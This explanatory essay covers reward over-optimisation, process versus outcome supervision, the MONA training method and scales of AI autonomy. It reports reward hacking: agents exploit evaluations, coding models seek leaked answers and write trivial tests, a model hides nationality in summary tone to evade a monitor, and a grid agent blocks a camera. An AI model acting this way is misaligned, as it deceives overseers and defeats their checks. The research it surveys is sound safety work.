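One of those models, a small version of Meta's Llama, occasionally wrote reasoning that alarmed the researchers, who called this the "uh-oh moment". The rewards covered correct answers, layout and difficulty, so they did not discourage such reasoning. People discovered it by looking at the output.

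### When the score rises and quality falls

A roughly accurate evaluator is enough to improve a poor model. As training continues, the model produces more answers that the evaluator overrates, and its score can keep rising while its work gets worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the model exploits a particular flaw.

In the classic experiments, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges, because measuring true quality throughout training would have taken too many human labels. They called its score the gold score and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then selected answers, or trained a model to produce answers, that scored higher on a small reward model, the proxy, and measured how the gold score changed.

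They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by a distance d, the square root of the average log ratio in the penalty described earlier. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the best proxy score, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed R = d(α − β log d). In both formulas, α reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and β reflects how quickly its flaws outweigh that help. (This β is unrelated to the one in the penalty.) If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the first formula gives a gold score that peaks at 1 at a distance of 2 and falls back to its starting value of zero at a distance of 4. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so it can't be used to tell when to stop.

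Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy was hardly better than chance. The penalty for moving away from the starting model was less useful than its wide use suggests, because it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

Errors that consistently favour certain answers are more damaging than random errors in the evaluator. Under simple assumptions, random errors would make real progress smaller than the score indicates, but quality would still rise, so they don't easily explain a fall in quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge model's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Known biases favour long answers, flattery and answers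 that include assurances of their own correctness. If a judge gives padded answers an extra tenth of a point, training can raise the score by that tenth on every question without improving any of the answers.

Later measurements show the same pattern with newer kinds of evaluator. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that when DeepSeek trained against its reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while performance on programming problems fell. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell by only a few points, while the proxy score climbed to 72 percent. In a science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a similar rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly, without a reward model.

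Researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. Rubric Dropout removes a random part of the rubric at every training step, so the model never trains on the same version twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts, since a model can otherwise meet a rubric's stated criteria while its answers get worse overall.

A model can't flatter an automatic check, but it can still pass some checks without doing the work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often agents with tools exploit the evaluation instead of completing the task. One comparison used DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which share a base model but differ in their later training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, gives exploit rates of 0.6 percent for V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero. That suggests reinforcement learning encouraged the behaviour, but two models from one family aren't enough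 to confirm it.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested leading programming models on new problems in a setting where the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to training environments where the models could access the answer and learned to take the shortcut. Developers can't distinguish copied work from original work by checking only the result, which is one reason some also reward individual steps.

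### What people still decide

A defender of automated training could reply that people still control it because they write the principles, choose the tasks and audit the results. Several of the cases above support this, and in two of them people stepped in for reasons other than the training score. Bai and colleagues noticed that models trained for too long became harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers about harmful subjects. They rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

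Counting labels does understate human influence, since rewriting one principle can change thousands of machine verdicts. More labels also don't guarantee better direction, as the evasive models showed. But someone who writes a principle settles a general question and leaves the evaluator to apply it. Control over the results then depends heavily on the audit, which has two weaknesses.

Scale is one reason human reviewers can miss faults in training. Suppose a fault appears in 1 of every 10,000 answers. It would occur about 530 times in a run the size of R1-Zero's, but a person who read 1,000 random answers would have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. Auditors can do better by searching for particular faults, if they know what to look for.

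Models often carry out the audit too. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to give rewards during training and to grade the finished systems. Physicians had written the criteria for the medical test, which is a safeguard, but any bias in how the model applies criteria could raise both the rewards and the final grades. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that gains measured by a system's own grading may not hold up under a stronger evaluator.

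*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds criteria resembling rubrics in the technical reports for several Chinese models, including Kimi K2, Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V4's developers report using rubrics to guide training data and a model to judge tasks that are hard to verify. GLM-5's developers list criteria for conversation such as creativity, expressiveness and consistency over a long exchange. Some developers clearly now train on machine judgements of open-ended work. But the survey describes such practices as often only partly documented, so it is much harder to establish how many human judgements went into the grades or how often a person checks them.

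## Should training judge each step or only the result?

Outcome supervision is training that judges only the final result, so it rewards a right answer along with any mistakes that happened to lead to it. Process supervision judges each step of the work.

Suppose 16 of a school's 64 pupils walk to school, and a model has to give the percentage. It writes:

1. The fraction who walk is 16/64.
2. Cancel the 6 in the top number and the 6 in the bottom number, which leaves 1/4.
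3. 1/4 is 25 percent.

The answer is right, but step 2 isn't a valid way to simplify a fraction. If 13 of 39 pupils walked, cancelling the 3s would give 1/9 instead of 1/3. Outcome supervision gives this solution the full reward, so training makes the model more likely to use the false rule. Under process supervision, the evaluator marks step 2 as wrong and the solution loses reward despite its correct answer.

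### Two experiments in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on school mathematics. One version of the model started from five worked examples and then learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate solutions written by people, which is a form of process supervision because the training covers every step.

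Each version wrote 96 solutions to a problem. The researchers picked one by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model trained on either final answers or human labels for each step. People then checked the reasoning in a sample of the solutions with right answers.

| Training | Method of picking a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
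| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but with training on results, more of the right answers came from bad reasoning. In one solution, the model worked out that a man uses 6 face masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and correctly concluded that he uses 12 every two days. The reasoning figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8 percent figure would be 7.9 percent if both raters had to mark an error, and 31.7 percent if one was enough.

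The reward model trained on final answers unexpectedly learned to judge steps. Its verdicts matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but matched labels based on the final answer only 77 percent. This may be because recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this finding may not hold outside mathematics. A bad step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, but in other work bad behaviour can improve the result, such as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

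That study used fewer than 10,000 step labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of models built on GPT-4, used about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 harder problems. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake.

The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, not the model that wrote the solutions. The reward model estimated the chance that each step was correct, and the researchers multiplied these chances to score the whole solution. If it gave the three steps about the pupils 0.99, 0.05 and 0.98, the solution would score about 0.05.

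Two reward models were compared on 500 test problems. For each problem, each model selected the solution it rated highest out of 1,860. The model trained on steps selected a solution with the right answer 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the model trained on final answers. The most common answer among the solutions was right 69.6 percent of the time.

The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, which could have affected the comparison. The researchers therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large step judge instead of human labellers. Step labels still worked better. Most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so marking the whole attempt wrong gives little information, while a step label shows where the mistake is.

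Safer training methods sometimes make a model less capable, an effect known as an alignment tax. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) described this tax as negative, at least in mathematics, because the method that rewarded human-approved reasoning also performed better. A reply on the forum LessWrong objected that the experiments measured capability and supported the safety claim only by analogy. The criticism is fair, because nobody had tested whether labelling each step prevented harmful behaviour.

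### Labelling steps automatically

Lightman and colleagues used about 67 step labels per problem, whereas outcome supervision needs only one known answer. Researchers soon looked for ways to label steps without people. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a common method in which a model completes a partial solution many times. The score for the last step in the partial solution is the share of attempts that reach the known answer, so if six of eight succeed, the step scores 0.75.

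This method measures whether a step helps to reach the right answer, not whether the step is valid. In the pupils example, step 2 leaves 1/4, and almost any continuation from there gives 25 percent, so the false rule would score close to 1. The labels can still help find where failed attempts went wrong, but they are based on the final result and don't assess the reasoning itself. *GRAIL* (2026) also reports that training on automatically produced labels often gives worse performance.

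A model can learn to check steps without step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model wrote out its reasoning, judged each step and then judged the final result. It was rewarded only for its judgement of the final result, but its judgements of the steps improved too. This fits the earlier finding that a reward model trained on answers came to judge steps. It also has the same limit, because the improvement depends on good steps being correlated with good results.

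### Why DeepSeek rejected step rewards, and what it did next

DeepSeek tried step rewards early in its work on R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, gives the company's reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also found that using a model to judge steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining the judge complicates the whole process. A more basic objection, raised in *DeepSeek-R1*, is that making a model follow human patterns of reasoning may prevent it from finding better ones.

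Later work supports the concern about reward hacking. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques, with a process reward for critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, the process reward rose while the reward for correct verdicts fell. The model had learned to repeat the same criticism, so the researchers told the judge to check for repetition first.

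But in late 2025, Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek observed that models rewarded only for final answers still often wrote invalid proofs, and that many proofs have no final number to check. Their proof verifier addresses both problems by judging the reasoning of a whole proof, though it doesn't score each step separately.

In the last two rounds of training, software also replaced the experts who had labelled proofs. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and the model trained to catch invented flaws checked the verifier's criticisms. If this check confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no flaws, the proof received full marks. This procedure judges the reasoning without using a known answer, unlike the method of finishing a solution many times. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International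 Mathematical Olympiad.

By 2026, researchers were using step judges to choose among a model's answers and to work out which steps deserved credit. They were also using these judges outside mathematics. *BioPRM* (2026) checks each step of written biology lab procedures, and *PRO-Step* (2026) checks whether each step of an answer follows logically and is supported by the documents the model found. Agents' actions are harder to judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a single action often isn't clearly right or wrong, so step judges for agents must estimate the action's value from what eventually happens.

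Some methods combine rewards for steps and results. The survey of automatic labelling describes a method for programming that rewards good reasoning only if the finished program is correct. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using a step judge as the main reward, because training can exploit the judge's systematic errors. Results alone are also a weak guide. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes models that reached correct answers to science questions by guessing and checking instead of deriving them. It suggests penalising bad methods during training, but its explanation that outcome rewards caused the behaviour is still a conjecture.

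Unlike most work, formal mathematics has a checker, Lean, that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Rewarding accepted proofs therefore judges the steps as well as the result, so developers have less need to choose between the two.

### The safety argument

A system rewarded for results can learn any plan that scores well, including plans that people would reject if they understood them. Rewarding steps that a person understands and approves reduces the incentive to learn such plans.

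In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take the action they expect their overseer would rate most highly after careful thought, instead of pursuing a goal by whatever means work. Steven Byrnes (2026) explains in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* that an agent trying to obtain a high rating in the future can succeed by manipulating the person who gives it. But if the person's present judgement decides which plans the agent follows, a plan to brainwash them scores badly before the agent can carry it out.

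Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, of the research organisation Ought, extended the argument to AI systems in general in 2022. They wanted developers to build systems from steps whose roles people could understand, and to trust a result because of how the system reached it. This would help most with questions such as long-term policy, where nobody can wait decades to see whether the advice was good. They also expected strong pressure to train whole systems on one measure of success instead, since doing so usually improves that measure.

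Uesato and colleagues argued that judging each action could remove an incentive to manipulate people. An assistant rewarded for a user's total satisfaction could gain by nudging the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the user instead rates each action separately, a later change in their preferences does not increase the reward for the action that caused it.

### How MONA works

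Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this argument into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and with the rewards that follow:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA credits the action only with

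r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must give it without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn to make long-term plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A judge checks whether the tests are correct but not whether they cover the whole problem, so careful and trivial tests both earn 0.9. The program then earns 0.5 on the careful tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. With γ at 1, ordinary training adds the two rewards, crediting careful tests with 1.4 and trivial tests with 1.9, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits both with 0.9, so it doesn't reward the model for making its later work easier.

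Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model. Under ordinary training, the model earned high rewards by writing tests that were too simple, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. Under MONA, it earned lower rewards during training but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same reward at each step, so step rewards alone hadn't solved the problem. The difference was that ordinary training also counted the reward for the program towards the choice of tests.

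In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time.

Ordinary training led the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but stressed how little money an otherwise identical English teacher had left. The monitor detected almost none of this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

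The last test was a simple grid world in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in. Agents that planned far ahead learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block so they could push both blocks in and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in only one. When the researchers added errors to its approval scores, it did the task less reliably. Letting it plan a few steps further ahead helped, but letting it plan too far ahead brought the cheating back.

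In all three tests, systems trained with MONA earned less of the reward that training measured. Some of that lost reward came from cheating, so losing it was an improvement. But the method would also stop a system from learning good strategies that its overseers can't recognise. The researchers' example is a move by AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They intended it for systems whose cheating people can no longer detect.

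### Objections and replies

**Approval limits what a system can learn.** Byrnes gives the example of an AI that is meant to invent nanotechnology and considers an idea its overseer has never heard of. The overseer can't say whether the idea is worth trying. Farquhar and colleagues reply that people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't have produced, so the system can still exceed its overseer. An overseer can also get help from a team of researchers or other AI systems.

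These replies raise the limit without removing it. How much the limit matters depends on the task. In Go, the rules determine who won, so a surprising winning move does no harm and the limit is a serious drawback. For a system that manages a company's money, a surprising plan might be brilliant or might exploit a flaw in how the company measures profit, so giving up some brilliant plans is more reasonable.

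Human labels are expensive, but developers can reduce the cost by choosing carefully which solutions people label. Lightman and colleagues estimated that concentrating on convincing wrong solutions made each label about 2.6 times as useful. Automatic labels are cheaper, but some kinds remove the protection that MONA is meant to provide. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the task. The model again learned to hide the applicant's nationality, because doing so improved the result and therefore the approval.

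The common way of labelling a step, by finishing the solution from that step many times, has the same weakness. For safety, an automatic judge has to assess the step itself, as DeepSeek's verifier does with proofs. But such a judge is only a substitute for a person. An agent may consider far more plans than people could read, and Byrnes asks what happens when the judge's assessment differs from theirs. Neither he nor anyone he cites has a convincing answer.

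A system can also learn steps that only look good. MONA removes the reward for setting up a later trick, but a trick completed in one step can still be rewarded. For example, a model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, or flatter the person who approves its actions. Training on a model's stated reasoning can also change those statements without changing its behaviour.

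Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and argue that single-step tricks are usually easier to catch. They advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. That becomes harder as systems grow more capable, because a single step can do more damage. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, has warned that a model may already pursue aims of its own that the reward for the current step doesn't encourage. Removing an incentive to cheat therefore doesn't guarantee that the model won't cheat.

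These objections weaken the claim that step approval makes a system safe, but not the narrower claim that it removes one reason for the system to deceive people. The evidence for that narrower claim comes from small experiments designed to produce cheating, two of which had only two steps. The experiments support the mechanism, but they can't show how well the method would work for an agent that takes hundreds of actions.

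### Human judgement without a human present

Judging steps in training lets people influence actions that nobody will later approve one by one. Suppose reviewers reject an edit that makes a test pass by changing its expected answer from 180 to 190. If training generalises well, a programming agent working unsupervised overnight will be less likely to make that kind of edit.

Reviewers who judge an agent's steps during training can't refuse a particular edit once the agent is in use, as someone approving its actions could. Their influence also depends on how closely the new situation resembles the ones they judged. Reviewers who have assessed thousands of edits to test files may never have considered whether an agent should put new prices on a live site.

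## How are levels of autonomy defined, and what do they leave out?

Training influences what an agent tends to do, but once the agent is in use, someone still has to decide which actions it takes alone. Engineers have described such arrangements with numbered levels since the 1970s, first for underwater robots and later for cars, and researchers now write similar scales for AI agents. The same number can mean different things on different scales. Level 5 on one widely used scale means that a computer acts only after a person approves, while on another it means that a car needs no driver.

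### Who decides, and who is told

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how a person and a computer could share the remote control of underwater vehicles. They proposed ten levels, which later papers usually summarise like this:

1. The computer offers no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
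5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It acts and ignores the person.

At levels 1 to 4 the person makes the decision, with increasing help from the computer. If the person does nothing, the computer waits at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6, which is the difference between having a person in the loop and having one on the loop. From level 7 upward the computer decides, and the levels differ only in what the person finds out.

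A single level can't describe a system that does some kinds of work alone and not others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, therefore split the work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and rated each separately. Suppose a programming agent reads the online shop's files and finds the fault in the discount function without asking, but needs approval to edit. It would rate high on gathering and analysing, and around level 5 on deciding and acting. If the agent only recommended an edit and the programmer typed it in, its rating for acting would drop to the lowest level, while its ratings for gathering and analysing wouldn't change.

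### Who must be ready to take over

The standard scale for cars comes from SAE, an engineering organisation that first issued it in 2014. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The two most important boundaries are on either side of level 3. Up to level 2 the driver watches the road, and from level 3 the system does. If the system can't handle a situation at level 3, the driver is expected to respond to a request to intervene, according to the older wording in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*. At level 4 the car must handle the situation even if the driver doesn't respond.

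A level describes the feature in use, not the car, so the same car can be at different levels on one trip. The level also reflects the role the designers intended. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control, a level 1 feature, still has the role of driver.

SAE's scale measures how the driver and the car share the job of driving over time, not every decision the car can make. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count towards the level because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged, so a car can brake by itself in an emergency and still be at level 0.

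### The user's role

Feng and colleagues named their five levels for AI agents after what the user does. To show that the level is a design choice, they used the same model, tools and request at all five levels. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and the user asks it how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

1. **Operator.** The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on request and offers to complete lines of code.
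2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. The agent reads the reports, while the user keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. The user can take over any of the agent's work.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and the user advises. The user can ask it to postpone the data analysis until they have seen its research questions, but may have no way to edit its work or take control.
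4. **Approver.** The agent shows its plan without waiting for comments and chooses the datasets itself. It contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs permission, for instance to get past a login screen. Before writing the report it proposes a format and asks for a yes or no, where a level 3 agent might have asked what the user wanted.
5. **Observer.** The agent does everything, from the first plan to a polished report with figures. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch.

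The user's power shrinks from doing the work to editing it, requesting changes, accepting or refusing, and finally only stopping everything. But the same labels can carry different powers when other people adopt them. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the scale for public offices and similar regulated settings, and its observer can intervene as well as watch.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) had already named levels of autonomy after the AI's role: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent, with a level 0 for no AI. Its "consultant" is an AI that gives advice when a person asks for it, whereas Feng and colleagues use the word for a person who gives advice while the AI does the work. Morris and colleagues say greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but does not mean they should always be used. Feng and colleagues stress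 instead that a more capable model makes a better agent at every level, including the lowest.

### What a system can do and what it may do

An employee may be able to sign a contract and still need a manager's permission. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, applied this idea to AI agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. One of their scales, from C1 to C5, rates what a system can do. The other, from A1 to A5, rates what the organisation allows it to do:

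- **A1, "hands on":** a person calls the agent for a single, limited task.
- **A2, "instructions on":** the agent gives advice, and people carry it out.
- **A3, "eyes on":** the agent carries out work in several steps under supervision. Its actions need approval, unless they are reversible or come with other safeguards.
- **A4, "mind on":** people set the goal and the limits but don't approve individual actions, some of which may be irreversible.
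- **A5, "mind off":** people set policies, and the agent makes the decisions within them.

A system's capability sets the highest feasible level of autonomy, and a risk assessment can then lower it. One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Zheng and colleagues rated it C4 but ran it at A3, because an unchecked repair could corrupt other data. Another helps engineers with about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is rated C3 but only gives advice, at A2, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. These cases show that a company can use the two scales in practice, but not that doing so prevented accidents.

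| Scale | Levels | What the level measures | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 1–10 | Who decides, and what the person is told | The computer offers no help | The computer ignores the person |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | One rating for each of four functions | How far the computer gathers, analyses, decides and acts | A person does all four | The computer does all four |
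| SAE | 0–5 | Who drives, watches the road and takes over | A person does all the driving | The car drives wherever a person could |
| Morris and colleagues | 0–5 | The AI's role | No AI | A fully autonomous agent |
| Feng and colleagues | 1–5 | The user's role | The user does the work, with help | The user can watch or switch off |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | A1–A5 | What the organisation allows | One limited task per call | Decisions within set policies |
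| Zheng and colleagues, capability | C1–C5 | What the system can do | Returns a result when called | Runs a whole operation |

### One coding agent on three scales

Suppose Claude Code repairs the discount function in auto mode, where a second model, rather than the programmer, reviews most actions. The agent edits the file, runs the test and shows what it has done. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale this is level 7, because the computer acts and then informs the person. In Manual mode, where the programmer approves each edit, the same repair would be level 5.

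The agent's level on the scale by Feng and colleagues is less clear. It fits level 4, where the user is an approver, if the test is how often the agent needs the user, because it rarely needs the programmer. But the programmer can interrupt, give new instructions or open the file and finish the edit by hand. If the level depends on what the user can do, the agent is at level 2, where the user is a collaborator and can take over the work.

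On the scale of permission, A3 allows reversible actions without approval. Zheng and colleagues' example of reversibility is a coding agent that saves its changes to a version-controlled repository. By that standard the repair is A3, but A3 also assumes that somebody is supervising. If the programmer has gone to lunch, nobody is overseeing the individual steps, and the arrangement looks more like A4.

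The scales give different results because each measures something different. If the agent also puts the new price on the live site without asking, and then reports it, it stays at level 7 on the first scale and the user's role on the second barely changes. The change that matters most to the shop shows up only on the third scale, where A3 would require approval or another safeguard because the release is no longer easy to reverse once customers have paid.

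### What a single number hides

In the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force advising the US Department of Defense urged the department to abandon levels of autonomy. After reviewing many department-funded studies of levels, it called them "counter-productive" because they drew attention to the computer rather than to how people and computers work together. They also implied that a vehicle could stay at one level for a whole mission, when some functions may need a person while others run alone at the same time.

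The task force thought part of the trouble was that military planners had misread Sheridan's levels. The levels were a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given time, but planners treated them as a roadmap, with each level as the next thing to build. This led to brittle designs that needed extra staff to cover the gaps. The task force also believed the military used too little autonomy, partly because talk of levels fed fears of machines acting without limits.

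The task force wanted designers to state which functions go to the person and which to the computer, instead of assigning a level. Designers would do this separately for each kind of user, from the operator of one vehicle to the mission commander, and for each phase of the mission. They would also have to state the trade-offs, such as accepting a plan that is precise in expected conditions but fails in unexpected ones. Such a description is more informative than a number, but it takes longer to write and is harder to compare across systems.

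Software operates at several levels at once just as often. Safin and Balta describe a checkpoint, a fixed pause for human review, which moves a system toward level 4 at that step but doesn't change the level of the other steps. Averaging the levels across steps would be misleading. An agent that asks permission for 99 harmless edits and then deletes the customer database without asking would look less autonomous than a much safer agent that makes the 99 edits alone and asks before deleting anything.

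A single autonomy level for the whole agent can also hide which part of the loop a machine has taken over. If one programmer approves every command but lets a model judge the result, and another only judges the result, the first would rank as more in control on a scale that counts approvals.

Approval doesn't make an action easier to undo. Safin and Balta therefore treat reversibility as a property of the action, and add a separate five-level scale for agency. That scale runs from answering with supplied information, through read-only access and changes that are easy to undo, to final submissions and payments. An agent that scans new laws all day and posts summaries has high autonomy and modest agency, while one that sends official notices only on command has low autonomy and high agency. They need very different supervision, but a single scale of autonomy would put the second agent at the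 bottom even though its actions are more consequential.

Most scales leave out whether a system may refuse an instruction. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, uses the example of a guide dog, which follows its handler's commands but won't walk into traffic. Mirsky defines six levels of autonomy, modeled on the scale for self-driving cars, and describes what disobedience would look like at each one. Products don't always fit their level. Mirsky's example of level 1 is a grammar checker that changes nothing without the user's approval, but Mirsky notes that such tools now often correct mistakes without asking.

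A level describes the user's intended role, which people may not perform. SAE says so explicitly in its example of the inattentive driver, and Feng and colleagues warn that an approver may stop paying attention and agree to everything. The agent would still be at level 4 by design, so finding out how much supervision it gets requires measuring what users do.

### High automation with high control

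Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, disputes an assumption behind most of these scales, that more automation must mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes, so a system can be high on both. He also cites Sheridan's 2000 remark that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

A phone camera is one of his examples. It adjusts the focus and exposure and compensates for a shaking hand, while the user sees the picture in advance, chooses the moment and can tap to change the focus. Another is a device that gives pain medicine to hospital patients, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* takes through four designs:

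| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lock prevents overdoses | The patient squeezes a trigger, sensors and software help set a safe dose, and hospital staff monitor the devices |
| **Low human control** | A drip gives a fixed amount | A machine chooses the dose from body sensors and the time of day |

The bottom-right design is highly automated but can't measure how much pain the patient feels. The top-right design uses similar technology and also lets patients report their pain by squeezing a trigger.

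In each of these examples, though, the person and the machine control different things. The photographer chooses the subject and the moment, and the camera sets the exposure. There is still a trade-off within any single decision, since the camera can't set the exposure by itself and also leave that choice to the photographer. Shneiderman's argument therefore supports rating functions separately, as Parasuraman and colleagues did. It shows that automating one function needn't weaken a person's control over another, but not that a person can hand a function to a machine and keep the same control over it.

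Shneiderman also accepts that some systems should combine high automation with low control. An airbag, for example, has to inflate before anyone could approve it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) uses the same framework but treats high autonomy with low human control as a problem to avoid. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because airbags and pacemakers do a narrow job and their makers can test them thoroughly in advance. But a trading program that acts too fast for people to intervene can destabilise a whole market. Nobody can yet place most systems exactly on either axis, and Shneiderman says future research should develop objective measures of control and autonomy.

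### What levels are still good for

These criticisms apply most strongly to using levels as a guide to design. A level can still be a useful label. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defended levels in a 2018 article, *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*.

Labels could help users, who are often unsure of their own role. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and others hesitated to instruct it because they didn't know how far it would go. A user labeled an "approver" can at least expect the agent to contact them when it needs a decision. Zheng and colleagues point out that a company's lawyers and risk managers review agents alongside its engineers, and that they need a few levels they can all apply in the same way.

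Standards also need shared terms. FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, lists levels of automation from high to low. SAE's levels give carmakers a common way to describe driving features. They work reasonably well because each level applies to a particular feature and defines what the driver must do. "Level 3" is much vaguer when applied to an agent that can write code, send emails and spend money.

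Feng and colleagues propose **autonomy certificates**, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate, which other developers and agents could read. A new tool or environment would require a renewal.

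Certificates could correct a weakness in some AI companies' safety rules, which treat an agent's ability to complete certain tasks alone as a warning sign. An agent that earns money by itself would trigger the warning, but one that needs a single click of approval would not. Feng and colleagues argue that the two agents pose similar risks because the click is so easy to give.

One proposed way to find an agent's level is an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help from a user. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, a user approves or rejects its actions in the next round, gives advice in the one after that, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. Its level depends on the least user involvement it needed.

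This test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, but the certificate is meant to limit what the agent does without help. An incompetent agent that never asks for permission could fail the first rounds and receive a low level, even though nothing stops it from acting alone and failing. A certifying body would also have to check that the agent actually stops and waits where its certificate requires. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI, so a certificate meant to guarantee human involvement would have to specify a human user.

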